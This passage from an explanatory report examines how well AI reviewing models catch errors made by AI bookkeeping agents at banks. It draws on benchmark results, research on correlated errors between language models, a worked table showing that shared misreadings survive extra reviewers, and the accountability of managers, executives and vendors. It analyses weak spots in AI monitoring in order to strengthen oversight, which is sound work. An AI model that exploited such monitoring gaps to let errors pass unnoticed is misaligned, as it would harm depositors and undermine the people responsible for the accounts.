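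The perfect scores on the first task mean less than they seem to, because every explanation in it was misleading. A program that always answered "misleading" would score 100 percent on that task and on the second, where GPT-5.5 recognised only about 12 of the 294 passages. The third score is also modest, since always choosing the most common type would give 37 percent.

In the first two tasks, the same models objected to nearly every explanation when they had the corrected figures but accepted nearly every passage when they had only the company's text. Some passages may be impossible to judge from the text alone, so the 4.1 percent partly reflects missing evidence. A reviewing agent would have the same problem if it received the 13-cent posting without the balance and the rate. The benchmark contains no honest passages, so it can't measure how often a more suspicious model would raise false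 alarms.

Even a capable reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and co-authors, compared the wrong answers of large groups of models. On one multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often than that, and two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same developer tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models. A bank that replaces both its agent and its reviewer with better models may therefore get fewer errors, but the reviewer may be more likely to make the same ones as the agent.

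*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later supported the same conclusion. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. There are many more ways to be wrong in bookkeeping than on legal questions with fixed options. But two models from different companies made the same cost-variance error in APEX-Accounting, so models evidently can share errors in accounting too.

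To see how shared mistakes affect a second check, suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 20,000 entries, and each reviewing model misses 10 percent of the errors it could recognise. In the last column, half the errors come from a misreading that all the models share, so no reviewer flags them.

| Reviewing models | Errors left if mistakes are independent | Errors left if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
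| None | 100 | 100 |
| One | 10 | 55 |
| Two | 1 | 50.5 |
| Three | 0.1 | about 50 |

The second and third reviewers cost as much as the first and catch almost no more errors. The 50 remaining errors are also the worst to leave in, because a shared misreading is likely to recur. Reviewing models could thus remove most of the random errors and leave the bias. If the bank tested a reviewer only on planted typing errors, it would measure a success rate of 90 percent when the real rate was 45 percent.

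Disagreement between models can still be useful. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, even though the majority often outvoted it. If a person reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, a wrong answer could go unreviewed only if all 15 gave it, which can't have happened on more than 1.6 percent of questions. There could be many disagreements to review, however. Giving the reviewer different evidence, such as the bank statement instead of the agent's summary of it, would probably help more than adding a fifteenth model.

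### Who is responsible when nobody noticed

A bank is responsible for its AI agents' errors even when it doesn't know about them. If an agent has underpaid depositors for three years, the bank owes them the money. The FSB says that even when machines do most of the monitoring, "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability". This includes AI that the institution bought from somebody else.

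Individual managers are usually judged on whether they took reasonable care. The UK has the clearest system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager at a bank has a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in those areas. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Financial Conduct Authority plans no new rules for AI, so the existing regime applies to AI agents. The Consumer Duty also applies, and it requires firms to monitor retail customers' outcomes, which gives a bank a reason to look for errors in its own favour.

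A manager would have trouble showing that they took reasonable steps if they let an agent post a million entries a day without any independent recalculation, but would have a much better defence if their team compared totals every day and missed a small bias within a sensible tolerance. Regulators have not yet set out what counts as reasonable for agents, so most cases will fall between these two.

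In the United States, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify its accounts based on what they know, so an error nobody noticed does not by itself make the certification false. But they also certify that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls. If a listed company has to restate its accounts, it must recover bonuses that executives received because of the misstated figures, even if the executives were not at fault. This includes restatements for errors that were immaterial in each year but too large to correct all at once, like the $20 expense in the SEC staff's example.

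Further down, whoever clicked "approve" may get the blame. Deutsche Bank's rule that developers answer for the code they commit is sensible if they have time to understand it. But nobody can properly check 20,000 entries a day, so applying the same rule to someone who approves that many would mostly give the bank a person to blame. The Horizon scandal shows the danger of holding people responsible for figures they cannot check.

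The vendor's responsibility depends mainly on the contract. The FSB mentions warranties and indemnities as a partial remedy when a vendor reveals little about its system. But software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If the bank pays $200,000 a year for the agent and the truncation costs $1.25 million a year, that limit would cover less than two months of the cost. The bank would also have to show that the model caused the error, rather than the bank's own instructions or an old rounding function. If the error favours the bank, the bank has no loss to claim until it repays its customers.

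A vendor could in principle notice that its model makes the same mistake at ten banks, which no single bank can see. But vendors usually can't see the banks' ledgers, and one that found such a fault might face claims from all ten. The FSB encourages firms to share information about AI incidents and near-misses, which would help if banks reported small faults as well as dramatic ones. But a bank that fixes a half-cent truncation error may not consider it an incident or report it, and the other nine would then keep making the same error.
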